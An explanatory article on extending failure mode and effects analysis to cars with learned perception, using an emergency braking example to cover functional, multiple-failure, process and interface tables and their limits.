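# Interface, multiple-failure and dynamic extensions of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for systems with machine learning

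## What does an ordinary FMEA do, and why does it take failures one at a time?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out, ideally during design, what happens when one part of a system fails. Engineers divide the system into items and list each item's failure modes, which are the ways it can fail, such as "no output" or "output too late". For each failure mode, they record in a table what it would cause, how people would notice it and what would limit the damage. The method developed around military hardware and is now also used for aircraft, cars, software and medical services.

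More recently, engineers have tried to apply FMEA to systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. Much of the danger in these systems comes from how components affect one another. These interaction hazards can arise even when each component meets its own specification. An ordinary FMEA handles them badly, largely because analysts consider one failure at a time.

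### Origins

Accounts of FMEA's origin differ. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (Reliability Analysis Center, 1993) credits NASA, and the engineering society SAE dates formal methods to the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry began to demand them. The US armed forces have the stronger claim because they issued a written procedure, MIL-P-1629, in 1949, though NASA's contractors were using many variants by the early 1960s.

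SAE published its first FMEA procedure in 1967. The military standard MIL-STD-1629 followed in 1974, at first for ships. Its 1980 revision covered all Department of Defense equipment but explicitly excluded software. Ford published a manual in 1988 that applied the method to manufacturing as well as design. In 1994 the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, told his department to rely more on commercial practice, and officials marked MIL-STD-1629 for cancellation. An SAE subcommittee wrote a successor that covers software, ARP5580, *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001). SAE reaffirmed it in August 2020.

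### The table

The columns of the table have changed little since the Department of Defense set them out in *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The analyst first draws block diagrams that show which item feeds which. Each row of the table then lists an identification number, the item, its function, one failure mode with its likely causes, and the phase of operation in which the failure happens. The row also lists the effects, the means of detection, the "compensating provisions" (a back-up, an alarm, something the operator can do), a severity class and remarks.

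The analyst finds failure modes by checking each output of an item against a short list. The item might operate too early, fail to operate when it should, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output, or deliver a degraded output. The analyst then traces each failure mode's local effect on the item itself, its effect on the assembly that contains the item, and its end effect on the whole system. The analyst rates severity by the worst potential consequence. The military scale has four classes, from a failure that requires only an unscheduled repair to one that may kill someone or destroy the weapon system.

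### Ranking the rows

A complex system can have thousands of parts, so engineers need an order in which to deal with the rows. The military method computes a criticality number for each failure mode:

$$C_m = \beta \, \alpha \, \lambda_p \, t$$

Here $\lambda_p$ is the failure rate of the part, $\alpha$ the share of its failures that take this form, $t$ the operating time, and $\beta$ the probability that the failure mode leads to the stated effect. The Reliability Analysis Center gives the example of a train whose brakes lock. The part fails 0.01 times per million hours, half of its failures lock the brakes, and the journey lasts 20 hours. Locked brakes derail the train one time in ten, which gives a criticality of 10⁻⁸. The other nine times the train skids to a halt, which gives 9 × 10⁻⁸. The Center objects that most analysts would record only the derailment, and so misstate what the failure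 usually does.

Car makers used a simpler method. They scored severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the three scores into a risk priority number. A 10 for detection means that the planned checks will almost certainly miss the problem. The product can be the same for failures with very different consequences. William Levinson, writing in Quality Digest (2020), compares a failure mode with scores of 10, 8 and 3 to one with scores of 3, 8 and 10. Both come to 240, but the failures that slip through can kill the customer in the first case and only annoy the customer in the second. Older practice compensated for this by requiring attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product.

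In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, and the German car industry association VDA merged their FMEA manuals into one handbook. The handbook replaces the risk priority number with an action priority (AIAG, 2019), which a lookup table sets to high, medium or low for each combination of severity, occurrence and detection scores. Severity carries the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. SAE's *J1739* (2021), the American practice for road vehicles, also introduced action priority. The handbook has a supplement for failures that occur while the customer is driving, in which the analyst scores how often the failure arises in use and how well the car monitors it.

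Even so, SAE calls the ranking "substantially subjective". For a resistor or a cable, the occurrence score can at least rest on published failure rates. But VDA notes in *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) that nobody has standardised failure probabilities for software, so an occurrence score for a neural network is an informed opinion.

### Two rows for an emergency braking function

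Suppose a car has an emergency braking function made of five components. A camera feeds a learned detector, which marks pedestrians and vehicles in each image. A radar measures the distance and closing speed of objects ahead. A tracker fuses the two into one list of objects with positions and speeds, a planner uses that list to decide whether to brake, and the brakes carry out the decision. The function can cause harm by braking when nothing is in the way or by failing to brake for an obstacle. VDA illustrates fault trees (diagrams that trace a system failure back to its causes) with much the same pair of failures, a wrongly activated emergency brake and a missed obstacle.

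Here are two rows of its FMEA, turned on their side. The scores and timings are illustrative.

| Column | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Camera with learned detector | Radar |
| Function | Report every pedestrian ahead | Report distance and closing speed of every object ahead |
| Failure mode | No detection of a pedestrian in plain view | No output |
| Cause | Too few night scenes in the training data | Broken cable |
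| Phase of operation | Town driving at night, 50 km/h | Town driving at night, 50 km/h |
| Local effect | Pedestrian absent from the detector's list | No radar data |
| Next higher effect | Tracker confirms the pedestrian from radar alone, half a second late | Tracker relies on the camera, with a rougher estimate of distance |
| End effect | Car brakes late and stops with little room to spare | Car brakes with a smaller margin; function degraded |
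| Detection in use | None | Tracker notices the missing messages; warning lamp |
| Compensating provision | Radar | Camera; alerted driver |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 7, 6, 7 | 6, 3, 2 |
| Risk priority number | 294 | 36 |
| Action priority | High | Low |

Row 1 has the higher severity because a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second. Its severity is below 10 because the radar, tracker, planner and brakes all work, and the car stops. Row 1 also scores badly on detection, which rates the checks made during development. A test set collected in the same way as the training data would probably have too few night scenes too.

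### The single-failure assumption

Both rows depend on the rule that, while the analyst works out the effects of an item failure, that failure "is to be considered the only failure in the system", as the Department of Defense puts it. In SAE's wording, the analyst assumes that all other components "are performing as designed". Typical ground rules add that every input to the item is present and at its nominal value.

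The department makes exceptions to this rule in the same paragraph. If nobody can detect the first failure, analysts must look for a second failure that could combine with it to cause a critical or catastrophic condition. For a safety device or back-up, they must also assume the condition in which it is needed, since a relief valve sticking shut has no effect until the pressure rises.

One reason FMEA takes failures one at a time is to limit the work. Five components and the six checklist conditions give 30 rows for the braking function, and taking those rows two at a time would give 435 pairs. SAE finds even single-failure analysis of software labour-intensive and advises limiting it to the elements on which safety or revenue depends. The extra work could also delay the analysis, which is nearly worthless once the design has settled. The Department of Defense blamed lateness, along with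 analysts working in isolation, for the method's limited effect on designs.

For hardware, there is also a good probabilistic argument for taking failures one at a time. If two parts each fail 0.5 times per million hours, independently of each other, the chance that both fail in a given hour is (5 × 10⁻⁷)², or about once in four trillion hours. A detectable fault gets repaired, so a second fault matters only if it happens almost immediately. If the first fault can go unnoticed for a thousand hours, the chance of having both is roughly a thousand times higher, which explains the exception for undetectable failures. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but VDA warns that software errors with a common cause, unlike the mostly random errors of hardware, can make several functions fail simultaneously.

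Finally, the rule fits a principle of safe design, that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. A single failure point is an item whose failure takes the system down because no back-up or alternative procedure compensates for it. The Department of Defense wants catastrophic and critical failure modes eliminated first, and requires a separate list of the single failure points that remain, with the reasons for keeping them. To check a design against that principle, an analyst needs only one row per failure, and can leave aside the harder question of what pairs of failures would do.

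### What the assumption leaves out

SAE cautions that a typical FMEA gives limited insight into multiple failures and into defects of timing and sequence. PTC's *Limitations of FMEAs*, a page from the software vendor's manual, adds effects on redundant items to this list. All of these limitations apply to the braking function.

In row 1 the radar makes up for the camera, and in row 2 the camera makes up for the radar. Each row is correct on its own, but if the radar cable has broken and the detector misses a pedestrian at night, the car does not brake at all. That outcome deserves a severity of 10, which appears in neither row. An analyst who followed the military exceptions would find this pair, because nothing in the car reveals the detector's miss. The detector returns the same empty list of pedestrians when the road is empty. But nearly every miss by a learned detector is hidden in this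 way, so an analyst who applied the exception faithfully would have to pair the detector's rows with every other row in the table, losing much of the work saved by taking failures one at a time.

The order of failures also matters. If the radar fails before the pedestrian comes into range and the detector then misses the pedestrian, the tracker never has anything to follow. If the detector misses the pedestrian first and the radar fails only after picking the pedestrian up, the tracker can carry the last known position forward for a moment, perhaps long enough for the planner to brake. Both cases involve the same two failures, so they look identical in a table without a column for sequence.

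Timing problems are subtler, because "too late" is a valid failure mode for a single item. Suppose the specifications allow the detector, tracker, planner and brakes 0.15 seconds each, and each normally takes 0.05. If all four slow to 0.15 seconds on a crowded street, each still meets its specification, but the chain takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.2, and the car travels more than five metres further before it begins to slow.

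A hazard can arise even when nothing has failed. SAE defines a failure as an item's inability to perform its required function within limits specified beforehand, so an item inside its limits gets no row in the FMEA. Suppose the detector's specification counts a pedestrian as found at a confidence of 0.5, while the planner, to avoid braking for shadows, acts only above 0.8. If the detector reports a pedestrian at 0.6, both components meet their specifications but the car drives on, which is an interaction hazard at the interface between them. VDA acknowledges that FMEA excludes risks from any state that nobody has specified or modelled, and that this limitation matters most for software, which has complex state transitions.

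### The extended forms

SAE sorts FMEAs into three types by where the failure modes come from. A functional FMEA has a row for each function, such as "detect obstacles". An interface FMEA has rows for the connections between elements and what passes over them, and a detailed FMEA has rows for individual parts or, in software, variables and instructions. Later work adds multiple-failure FMEA, with its double-failure matrix, and tables that a program generates from a model of the architecture. It also adds simulation-driven FMEA, which relies on fault injection (deliberately introducing faults), and use-related FMEA, which covers the errors people make in using the system.

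## Can an FMEA of functions describe how a learned component fails?

The two rows for the braking function started from components (a camera with its detector, and a radar), whereas a functional FMEA starts from what the system should do. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) describes a functional model as one that does not specify which hardware and software will perform the functions. Engineers can therefore start the analysis before anyone has trained a network. Functions also suit learned components because it is fairly easy to list the ways a report of a pedestrian might be wrong, while nobody can list the ways millions of learned weights might go wrong.

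### From a function to its failure modes

The analyst names the function with a verb and an object, such as "detect pedestrians", and writes a requirement that a test could check. The analyst then goes through a fixed list of ways to fail and describes each one that applies as a departure from that requirement. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) quotes the working rule that "the failure modes are measured in the same unit as the function".

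The detector's requirement follows from how the car stops. Suppose the car travels at speed $v$, the brakes start to act a time $t$ after the camera takes the image, and the car then slows at a rate $a$. It needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h, the car needs about 20 metres to stop on a dry road, assuming it brakes at 8 m/s² after the 0.6 seconds that the chain takes when every component runs at its limit. On a wet road, at 4 m/s², it needs about 32 metres. With some margin, the component might be required to report, in every image, each person within 40 metres who is in the lane or beside it, label that person a pedestrian, and give their sideways position to within half a metre, all within 0.15 seconds. These figures are illustrative too.

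The 2019 handbook of AIAG and VDA then gives seven ways for a function to fail:

- **No function:** the function does not work at all, or stops suddenly.
- **Partial function:** it performs below the requirement.
- **Degraded function:** its performance falls over time.
- **Intermittent function:** it starts and stops at random.
- **Unintended function:** it operates without a command, or at the wrong time.
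- **Exceeding function:** it operates above the acceptable limit.
- **Delayed function:** it operates after the intended interval.

Exceeding function and delayed function were new in 2019. Delayed function is the more useful of the two for the braking example, because an analyst must write down a time limit to use it.

Under another handbook rule, the analyst records a wrong input as a failure of the preceding function in the chain and leaves it out of the analysis of the current one. This avoids duplicate rows but brings back the single-failure assumption, because the analyst then assumes, when analyzing the tracker, that the detector's list is correct.

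### Adapting the categories to embedded AI

Campean and colleagues asked whether these categories still work when part of the system is a learned model. They distinguish between continuous and categorical outputs. A continuous output, such as a distance or a force, can take any value in a range, while a categorical output takes one of a fixed set of values, such as a country's speed limits. Learned components that pass on information mostly produce categorical outputs.

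Two of the seven categories, degradation and exceeding a limit, do not apply to categorical outputs. A reading of "60" on a speed sign is either right or wrong, and every wrong reading falls under partial function.

The researchers also added an eighth category, early function. Engineers could already classify an early output as unintended function or, for some continuous quantities, intermittent function. But two teams might then classify the same event differently, and nothing would prompt either team to ask whether an output could come too soon. The scheme works as follows for a categorical output.

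| Content of the output | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Incorrect | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| Missing | No function | No function | No function |

A correct output that arrives late is hard to classify. It counts as intermittent function if the system can make up for the delay and as no function if it cannot, so the analyst must know the effect before choosing the failure mode. But good practice is to judge the failure mode and the effect separately, so that the first judgement does not bias the second. Campean and colleagues propose that the specification should define beforehand how serious each length of delay is.

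They tried the scheme on a cruise control that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to match. Drivers complain that such systems brake harshly after reading a limit that is too low, or miss a sign and carry on too fast. The researchers analysed the feature as a team considering it for the first time would. The sign reader typically uses a convolutional neural network (a common kind of image-processing network) to turn camera images into two outputs, a categorical speed limit and a continuous distance to where that limit begins. Processing time is used to indicate whether the function acts early or late.

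The failure categories fitted the reader's two outputs, the distance and the limit, though "exceeding function" applied only to the distance, where the reader could report the right sign but place it too far away. The researchers analysed the outputs separately because one can be right while the other is wrong. They add that an analyst must allow for any correlation between them. Some correlation seems likely in practice, since a blurred image could make both wrong.

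The case study lists failure modes but leaves their effects for the next step. The researchers did not compare the list with faults that had occurred in real cars, so the study is evidence that the categories are usable, but not that they are complete. The single category for wrong values, partial function, is also coarse. It covers both reading a speed limit of 130 as 30, which makes the car brake hard on a motorway, and reading 30 as 130, which makes it speed through a village.

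### Rows for the learned detector

Here are the eight categories applied to the detector's requirement. The effects assume that the radar, tracker, planner and brakes all work.

| Category | Failure mode of the detector | End effect |
|---|---|---|
| No function | Leaves out a pedestrian in plain view | Tracker confirms the pedestrian from radar alone, half a second late; car stops with little room to spare |
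| Partial function | Labels a pedestrian at the kerb as a vehicle | Planner expects a parked car to stay put and brakes only after the pedestrian steps out |
| Degraded function | Gives worse positions each year, as streets fill with scooter riders that the training data lacks | Car brakes late for some riders and without need for others |
| Intermittent function | Reports a pedestrian in some images and not in others | Anything from no effect to late braking, depending on the length of the gaps |
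| Unintended function | Reports a pedestrian where there is only a shadow | Tracker finds no radar echo and drops the object |
| Exceeding function | Places a pedestrian a metre further to the side than they are | Planner takes the pedestrian to be on the pavement; car does not brake |
| Delayed function | Reports a pedestrian correctly, but after 0.3 seconds | Car travels two metres further before it begins to slow |
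| Early function | Reports a pedestrian 90 metres away | Car may slow for someone who would have crossed in time |

The exceeding row is the most serious. The radar measures distance and closing speed, so the tracker relies on the camera for sideways position. Nothing else in the car corrects an error in that position, so this one failure is enough to cause a collision. The component table did not show this because its row for the detector covered only a pedestrian the detector missed, and the radar compensates for that.

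No category covers the mismatch between the detector's and planner's confidence thresholds, because each component meets its own requirement. Intermittent function is also hard to record, because its effect depends on a pattern over time that one row cannot describe.

### Lists made for perception

A wrong label can be harmless or fatal depending on which label it is, so an FMEA of a classifier needs more specific failure modes than "partial function". In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki developed classification FMEA (CFMEA), a version of FMEA for classifiers. According to the survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), CFMEA identifies failure modes and levels of risk in the perception models of automated driving systems.

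The natural failure modes of a classifier are its confusions, in which it reports one class when the true class is another. With $n$ classes there are $n(n-1)$ possible confusions, so a detector with four classes (pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and background) has 12, and one with ten classes has 90. A missed pedestrian is a pedestrian confused with background. An analyst can merge many of these failure modes, since mistaking a van for a lorry, for example, should make little difference to braking. But deciding which to merge requires knowing what the planner does with each label.

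Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, started instead from hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), which chemical engineers use to analyse flows through pipework. The engineers apply guidewords such as "more" or "less" to attributes such as pressure, and ask what each deviation would cause. The resulting table is close to an FMEA, with deviations in place of failure modes.

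Molloy and McDermid, of the University of York, gave the classical guidewords meanings for perception. "No" became a failure to identify something relevant in the scene, and "as well as" became identifying something that is not there. "Other than" became a wrong classification, and "reverse" became a wrong sign, such as identifying an approaching pedestrian as walking away from the car. They also kept "more", "less", "part of", "early" and "late". They dropped "before" and "after" because they cared about what the system identifies in the scene, not the order in which it does so. They added "intermittent" because real perception systems identify an object, lose it and identify it again.

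Some of the ten guidewords overlap. "No", "less" and "part of" all describe things the system missed, and the pair concede that the list might shrink with experience to false positives and false negatives.

Some of their examples come from cars on the road. A Tesla misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light, which could make it slow down and surprise the driver behind. Another Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which they judged unlikely to be hazardous because the image would disappear as the car moved on. Whether a deviation is hazardous depends on the context, so they apply the method to scenarios, each with a road type, a goal, preconditions and a trigger.

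Each row of their table combines a function, a parameter and a guideword, for example lane centring, lane marking recognition and "less". The other columns give the deviation, hazard, road situation, consequences, causes and resulting safety requirements.

The analysis of camera-based lane centring covered six parameters. Applying ten guidewords to each would give 60 rows, but 26 remained after removing those that made no sense or repeated others. Each row was considered on a motorway, an A road and an urban street, which makes 78 cases for one driving aid with one sensor. Radar-based cruise control added 20 rows.

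The case study found that the same error has different consequences on different roads. If the car overestimates the curve ahead, it slows too much. On a motorway, another car then cuts into the gap, while on an A road the drivers behind overtake in frustration. Some rows of the FMEA led directly to safety requirements. For example, a reversed distance reading would put the car in front inside or behind one's own, which is impossible, so the software should detect and reject such values. The researchers defend this seemingly obvious requirement by recalling a medical device that killed two people partly because it did not respond to impossible values. Similarly, they answer the general complaint that competent designers would find these problems anyway by pointing out that faults of this kind are reaching cars on the road.

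Filling in effects by hand can introduce errors. The cruise control table correctly shows that a car gets too close to the vehicle ahead when it overestimates the distance. In the emergency braking table, the same error makes the car brake too early, and an underestimate makes it brake too late. These two effects appear to be swapped, so the table lists driver frustration for an overestimate when it should list a collision. An analyst who scored severity from this table would rate an overestimate as less severe than an underestimate, when the reverse is true.

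### An FMEA of the development process

*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies the FMEA format to the making of the model. Factories have long used process FMEA, whose rows are the steps of production. The researchers, most of them at the self-driving company Torc Robotics, treat machine learning as a production process with eleven steps, which run from requesting, collecting, checking and preprocessing data to training, deployment and feedback from the field.

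The analysis lists 37 potential failures across the eleven steps, each with a remedy. A late request for data may leave the model with training data from the wrong season, so requests should specify the season, place and time of day. A test set derived from the training data gives false confidence, so validation needs an independent one. A model that keeps learning after release may learn something wrong that no test has checked, so the remedy is to switch off this learning. Some remedies are weaker. The remedy for inadequate feature engineering (preparing useful inputs for the model) is to document the transformations, which would help someone trace the problem but would not fix it.

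A cause in one kind of table can be a failure mode in the other. "Too few night scenes in the training data" was a cause in the detector's row of the braking table. In an ML FMEA it is a failure mode of the data collection step, with its own causes and remedies. Schmitt and colleagues say that none of the methods they reviewed, including CFMEA, links pipeline steps to failure modes and known remedies in this way. From a process row, however, an analyst can predict little more than that the model will be worse, and not which pedestrians it will miss or what the car will do then.

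The method was introduced without a demonstration on a real project. A follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), reports applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. To address gaps in the original method, it adds a "Step Zero", in which developers define the problem and analyse hazards at the level of the whole system, and a step for constructing the ground truth or reward signals that the model learns from. It also provides new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the usual ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

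### The missing specification

Every functional category describes a departure from a requirement, but the function "detect pedestrians" does not come with a requirement. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that perception tasks are hard to specify, which is why engineers use machine learning for them. If someone could write down what makes a patch of an image a pedestrian, a programmer could implement it. Molloy and McDermid similarly observe that, for learned functions in general, the model learns behaviour that developers do not specify explicitly.

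Even the list of classes is unsettled. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) uses a legal text to derive the classes that a car should distinguish, and finds limited agreement between these and the categories in benchmark datasets. A detector may therefore do well on its benchmark while lacking a class that the law treats separately.

The required accuracy is just as hard to set for the detector alone. Salay and colleagues note that a missed vehicle may be hazardous nearby and benign far away. The thesis *Between environmental perception and decision-making* argues more generally that one can judge whether a missing or misclassified object leads to hazardous behaviour only by considering the rest of the processing chain and the situation on the road. The 40 metres in the detector's requirement came from this kind of reasoning, and would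 change with a slower planner, weaker brakes or a higher speed limit. So for perception, the analyst needs to know the effects to decide what counts as a failure, whereas a functional FMEA is supposed to name the failure first and trace its effects afterwards. Campean and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem with late outputs.

Suppose the engineers write a requirement anyway. If the detector must find every pedestrian, any real detector will fail regularly and the occurrence score will be near the top of the scale. If it must find 99 per cent of them, a single missed pedestrian is within specification and, on the usual definition of failure, gets no row in the FMEA table. The first version is more useful for tracing effects because it keeps the miss in the table, but a supplier could agree only to the second.

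Car safety standards divide the problem in a similar way. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) shows how both can fail to cover a hazard. It analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that the perception system judges suitable. If the system wrongly approves a road, drivers let go when they still need to steer.

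The ISO 26262 analysis classified this hazard as needing only ordinary quality management because the driver remains responsible. The ISO 21448 analysis gave the same event a severity of "severe and life-threatening injuries (survival probable)" and required a further assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues then assumed, for the example, that the risk was too high, and called for diverse sensing to check the road. A functional FMEA can hold both kinds of problem in one table if the analyst writes the requirement about the road rather than the health of the component.

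### Occurrence depends on the street

An FMEA gives each combination of failure mode and cause one occurrence score. A radar cable breaks at roughly the same rate whatever is in front of the car, but a learned detector's errors depend on its input. If a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 20 per cent at night, and a tenth of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen at night, its average miss rate is 2.9 per cent. That is about three times the daytime rate and about a seventh of the night-time rate.

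Molloy and McDermid separate three sources of uncertainty in a data-driven model: how well the model fits its task, how good the current input is, and whether the car is in a situation the model was intended for. Only the first is a property of the model alone. They also note that models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training, so the car may not detect that it is in a situation the model wasn't intended for.

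The analyst can split the rows by condition. The detector's eight rows become 96 if the analyst distinguishes day from night, dry from wet, and three types of road. The lane-centring tables split rows only by road type, which changes the consequences more than the error rate, and they list "environmental factors" among the causes. More splitting would give better scores, but nobody knows in advance which conditions matter. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* identifies the difficulty for driverless vehicles as finding a complete, or at least representative, set of scenes in which to investigate the effects.

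Molloy and McDermid think the work is manageable if the industry shares it. Makers of civil aircraft keep lists of known hazards for standard capabilities and extend them for new designs. When Airbus gave the A380 steerable landing gear, for instance, analysts could add the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line. Carmakers might share similar tables for cruise control and lane centring. That would divide the work of writing the rows, but the occurrence scores would still depend on each maker's model and training data.

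### Effects without causes

The causes column is the weakest part of these tables. Molloy and McDermid list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause in all 26 rows for lane centring, including those for missing lane markings and a reversed curve. The phrase covers everything the network might do wrong. Twenty rows for radar cruise control share the same three causes: a faulty unit, a misinterpretation of its data, and a value out of range. The analysts could hardly have done better at that stage, because they had deliberately left the implementation open and because people cannot easily see why a neural network gave a particular answer.

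Defenders of functional FMEA reply that the effects of a failure do not depend on its causes. Campean and colleagues note that an analyst needs to know the design solution to reason about causes, but not necessarily to reason about how the function fails. If the detector places a pedestrian a metre too far to the side, the car fails to brake whether the cause is a poor training set, an unusual coat or a programming error. The analyst can give that failure a severity of 10, and require a second source for sideways position, before anyone has trained the network.

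This is a good argument for using a functional FMEA to rate severity and design system-level safeguards, but it helps much less with ranking. Without causes, an occurrence score has little basis, and the engineers who must fix the failure do not know whether to collect night scenes, change the network or clean the labels. An ML FMEA can list candidate causes but cannot show which one applies to a particular miss.

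Contrary to the defenders' premise, the cause of a failure can also change its effect when a row relies on another component to compensate. The "no function" row assumes that the radar confirms the pedestrian half a second late. If the detector missed the pedestrian because of dark clothing, the radar is unaffected and the row is correct. If it missed a child because a parked van hid them, the van may well have hidden the child from the radar too, and then nothing compensates for the miss.

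## How are failures at the interface between learned perception and planning analysed?

An interface FMEA has a row for each connection, so the analyst has to ask what one side sends and what the other side does with it. This can expose the mismatch between the detector's confidence threshold of 0.5 and the planner's of 0.8, which has no row in a functional FMEA of the braking function.

### Listing the connections

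The analyst begins with a matrix that lists every component on both axes, and fills in a cell wherever one component passes something to another. *Development of an Interface Analysis Template for System Design Analysis* (Uddin, Campean and Khan, 2015) sorts these exchanges into five kinds: physical contact, spatial relations (position or orientation without contact), energy, material and information. It also scores each exchange from −2 (harmful to the system's function) to +2 (necessary for it). Here is a matrix for the braking function.

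| From ↓ / To → | Camera with detector | Radar | Tracker | Planner | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with detector | | Spatial: alignment | Information: pedestrians and vehicles | | |
| Radar | Spatial: alignment | | Information: distances and closing speeds | | |
| Tracker | | | | Information: object list | |
| Planner | | | | | Information: brake command |
| Brakes | Spatial: nose of the car dips | Spatial: nose of the car dips | | | |

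Eight of the 20 cells have entries. The two in the bottom row are easy to overlook. Hard braking tips the car forward, which tilts the camera and radar when the planner most needs accurate distances, and a data-flow diagram would not show this effect.

Uddin and colleagues add that many matrix methods leave out users and the natural environment. Including the driver, the road and the weather gives the braking function's matrix eight elements and 56 cells. The number of cells grows roughly with the square of the number of elements, but most cells stay empty, so the work depends mainly on the number of failure modes in each filled cell.

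### Failure modes for a connection

An interface table has "from" and "to" columns instead of an item column. The *Space Vehicle Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide* (Duphily, 2009) uses the example of the motor that unfolds a satellite's solar panels. Duplicate sets of electronics drive the motor, which has a main winding and a spare. In the functional table, a fault in the drive electronics has severity 3, loss of redundancy, because the spare set takes over.

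The interface table covers the wire from the drive to the motor, where one failure mode is a pulse that stays on. The main winding then overheats, and the spare is so close that the heat may destroy both. This failure is rated severity 1, loss of the mission, with a note that the heat must be evaluated. The functional table omitted this effect, the most serious one, because it treated the two windings as separate.

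For software, NASA uses one form for data and another for events. Data can be missing, wrong, out of range, out of sequence or overwritten. An event such as a brake command can fail to occur, stop abnormally, follow incorrect logic, or come at the wrong time or in the wrong order. NASA also tells analysts to check what happens when the same data item arrives twice in quick succession, since the program must use one value or the other.

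One of its examples is a program that reads 40 sources in rotation. If a partial failure leaves only 20, the program reads each of them twice as often, and new data may overwrite unprocessed data even though the remaining sources all work perfectly. According to NASA, some researchers have found more problems at interfaces than in any other aspect of software development.

Even so, these lists do not cover the confidence mismatch. The planner receives the correct number, 0.6, in the right order and on time, and then ignores it. Mayoral and Smith (2009), in *Extending FMECA to System of Systems (SoS) Interfaces*, address this kind of case, in which neither system has failed by its own definition but the receiver does not process part of what the sender puts out. They describe the sender's output and the receiver's limit as two probability distributions. The chance of a mismatch is the chance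 that an output falls on the wrong side of the limit. They then rank interfaces by an analogue of the military criticality number:

$$C = \gamma \, \beta \, \Pr(\text{mismatch})$$

Here $\beta$ is the probability that a mismatch makes the receiver lose its function, and $\gamma$ is the probability that this loss makes the mission fail. Suppose a tenth of the pedestrians the detector reports have a confidence below 0.8. In half of those cases the confidence does not rise in time for the planner to brake, and one in fifty of those ends in a collision because neither the driver nor the pedestrian reacts. The criticality is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or one collision per thousand pedestrians reported.

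This calculation gives the mismatch a place in the ranking, but Mayoral and Smith only proposed the method and did not report using it on a real system. They compared outputs and inputs in pairs and had not yet addressed combinations of degraded inputs. They also planned to start with cables and radio links and set aside the network layers that handle message content, although nearly all of a learned detector's errors are errors of content.

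### A real software interface

In the open-source driving software Autoware.Auto, the vehicle interface checks the software's commands, passes them to the car and reports back. Its developers listed what could fail at each step and how the software should respond. The main failures on the incoming side are listed below.

| Failure of incoming data | Response |
|---|---|
| Does not arrive in time | Come to a safe stop |
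| Out of order | Ignore anything older than the latest timestamp, and warn |
| Changes too rapidly | Smooth it with a low-pass filter |
| Out of range | Clamp it to configured limits, and warn if it is far outside them |
| Conflicting commands | Let a state machine make the commands consistent |
| Wrong | Validate it through the state machine |

The state machine is software that tracks the car's mode and accepts only the commands that fit that mode.

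The responses are convincing for every type of failure except "wrong". A program can detect a late or misordered message from the clock and timestamps alone, without knowing anything about driving. But the state machine would let through a command to steer five degrees left when the road goes right, because the command has a valid format, a fresh timestamp and a plausible value. For wrong data coming back from the car, the developers rely on every other component to validate its own inputs using domain knowledge.

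Some responses could also create other kinds of failure. A low-pass filter responds slowly to sudden changes, such as a command for emergency braking, so smoothing could delay a correct command. The developers list a malfunctioning filter among the failures, but not the delay that a working filter could cause. Their document also has no columns for effects or severity, where an analyst would have noticed the delay.

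*HALO* (2025) gives a similar table for the perception module of its racing-car software. The table lists every input and output signal, the type of failure each may have, and the safety component, if any, that handles the failure.

### The object list

Perception usually hands the planner a list of objects. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides the uncertainty in such a list into three parts: whether an object exists, what class it belongs to, and its state, such as position and speed. Suppose each entry in the braking function's list has six fields: existence, class, position, speed, uncertainty and age. Applying five failure modes (missing, wrong, late, repeated and out of order) to each field gives 30 FMEA rows for this one connection.

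| Field | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Missing: no entry for a pedestrian | Planner may not brake |
| Existence | Wrong: entry for a pedestrian who is not there | Planner may brake hard for nothing |
| Class | Wrong: cyclist listed as a pedestrian | Planner predicts walking pace and leaves too little room |
| Position | Out of order: an old list replaces a newer one | Pedestrian appears to step back to the kerb; planner releases the brakes |
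| Speed | Wrong: car ahead listed as faster than it is | Planner calculates that the gap is opening and does not slow down |
| Uncertainty | Missing: field left blank | Planner reads the blank as zero and relies fully on a rough position |
| Age | Wrong: time of sending in place of time of the image | A list 0.4 seconds old appears current; at 50 km/h, distances are wrong by 5.6 metres |

The last two rows describe disagreements about what a field means. They have no counterpart in a functional FMEA of the detector, and engineers can remove them with little effort by defining what a blank and a timestamp mean in the interface specification. For the effort involved, finding such disagreements is probably the main benefit of a plain interface table for perception.

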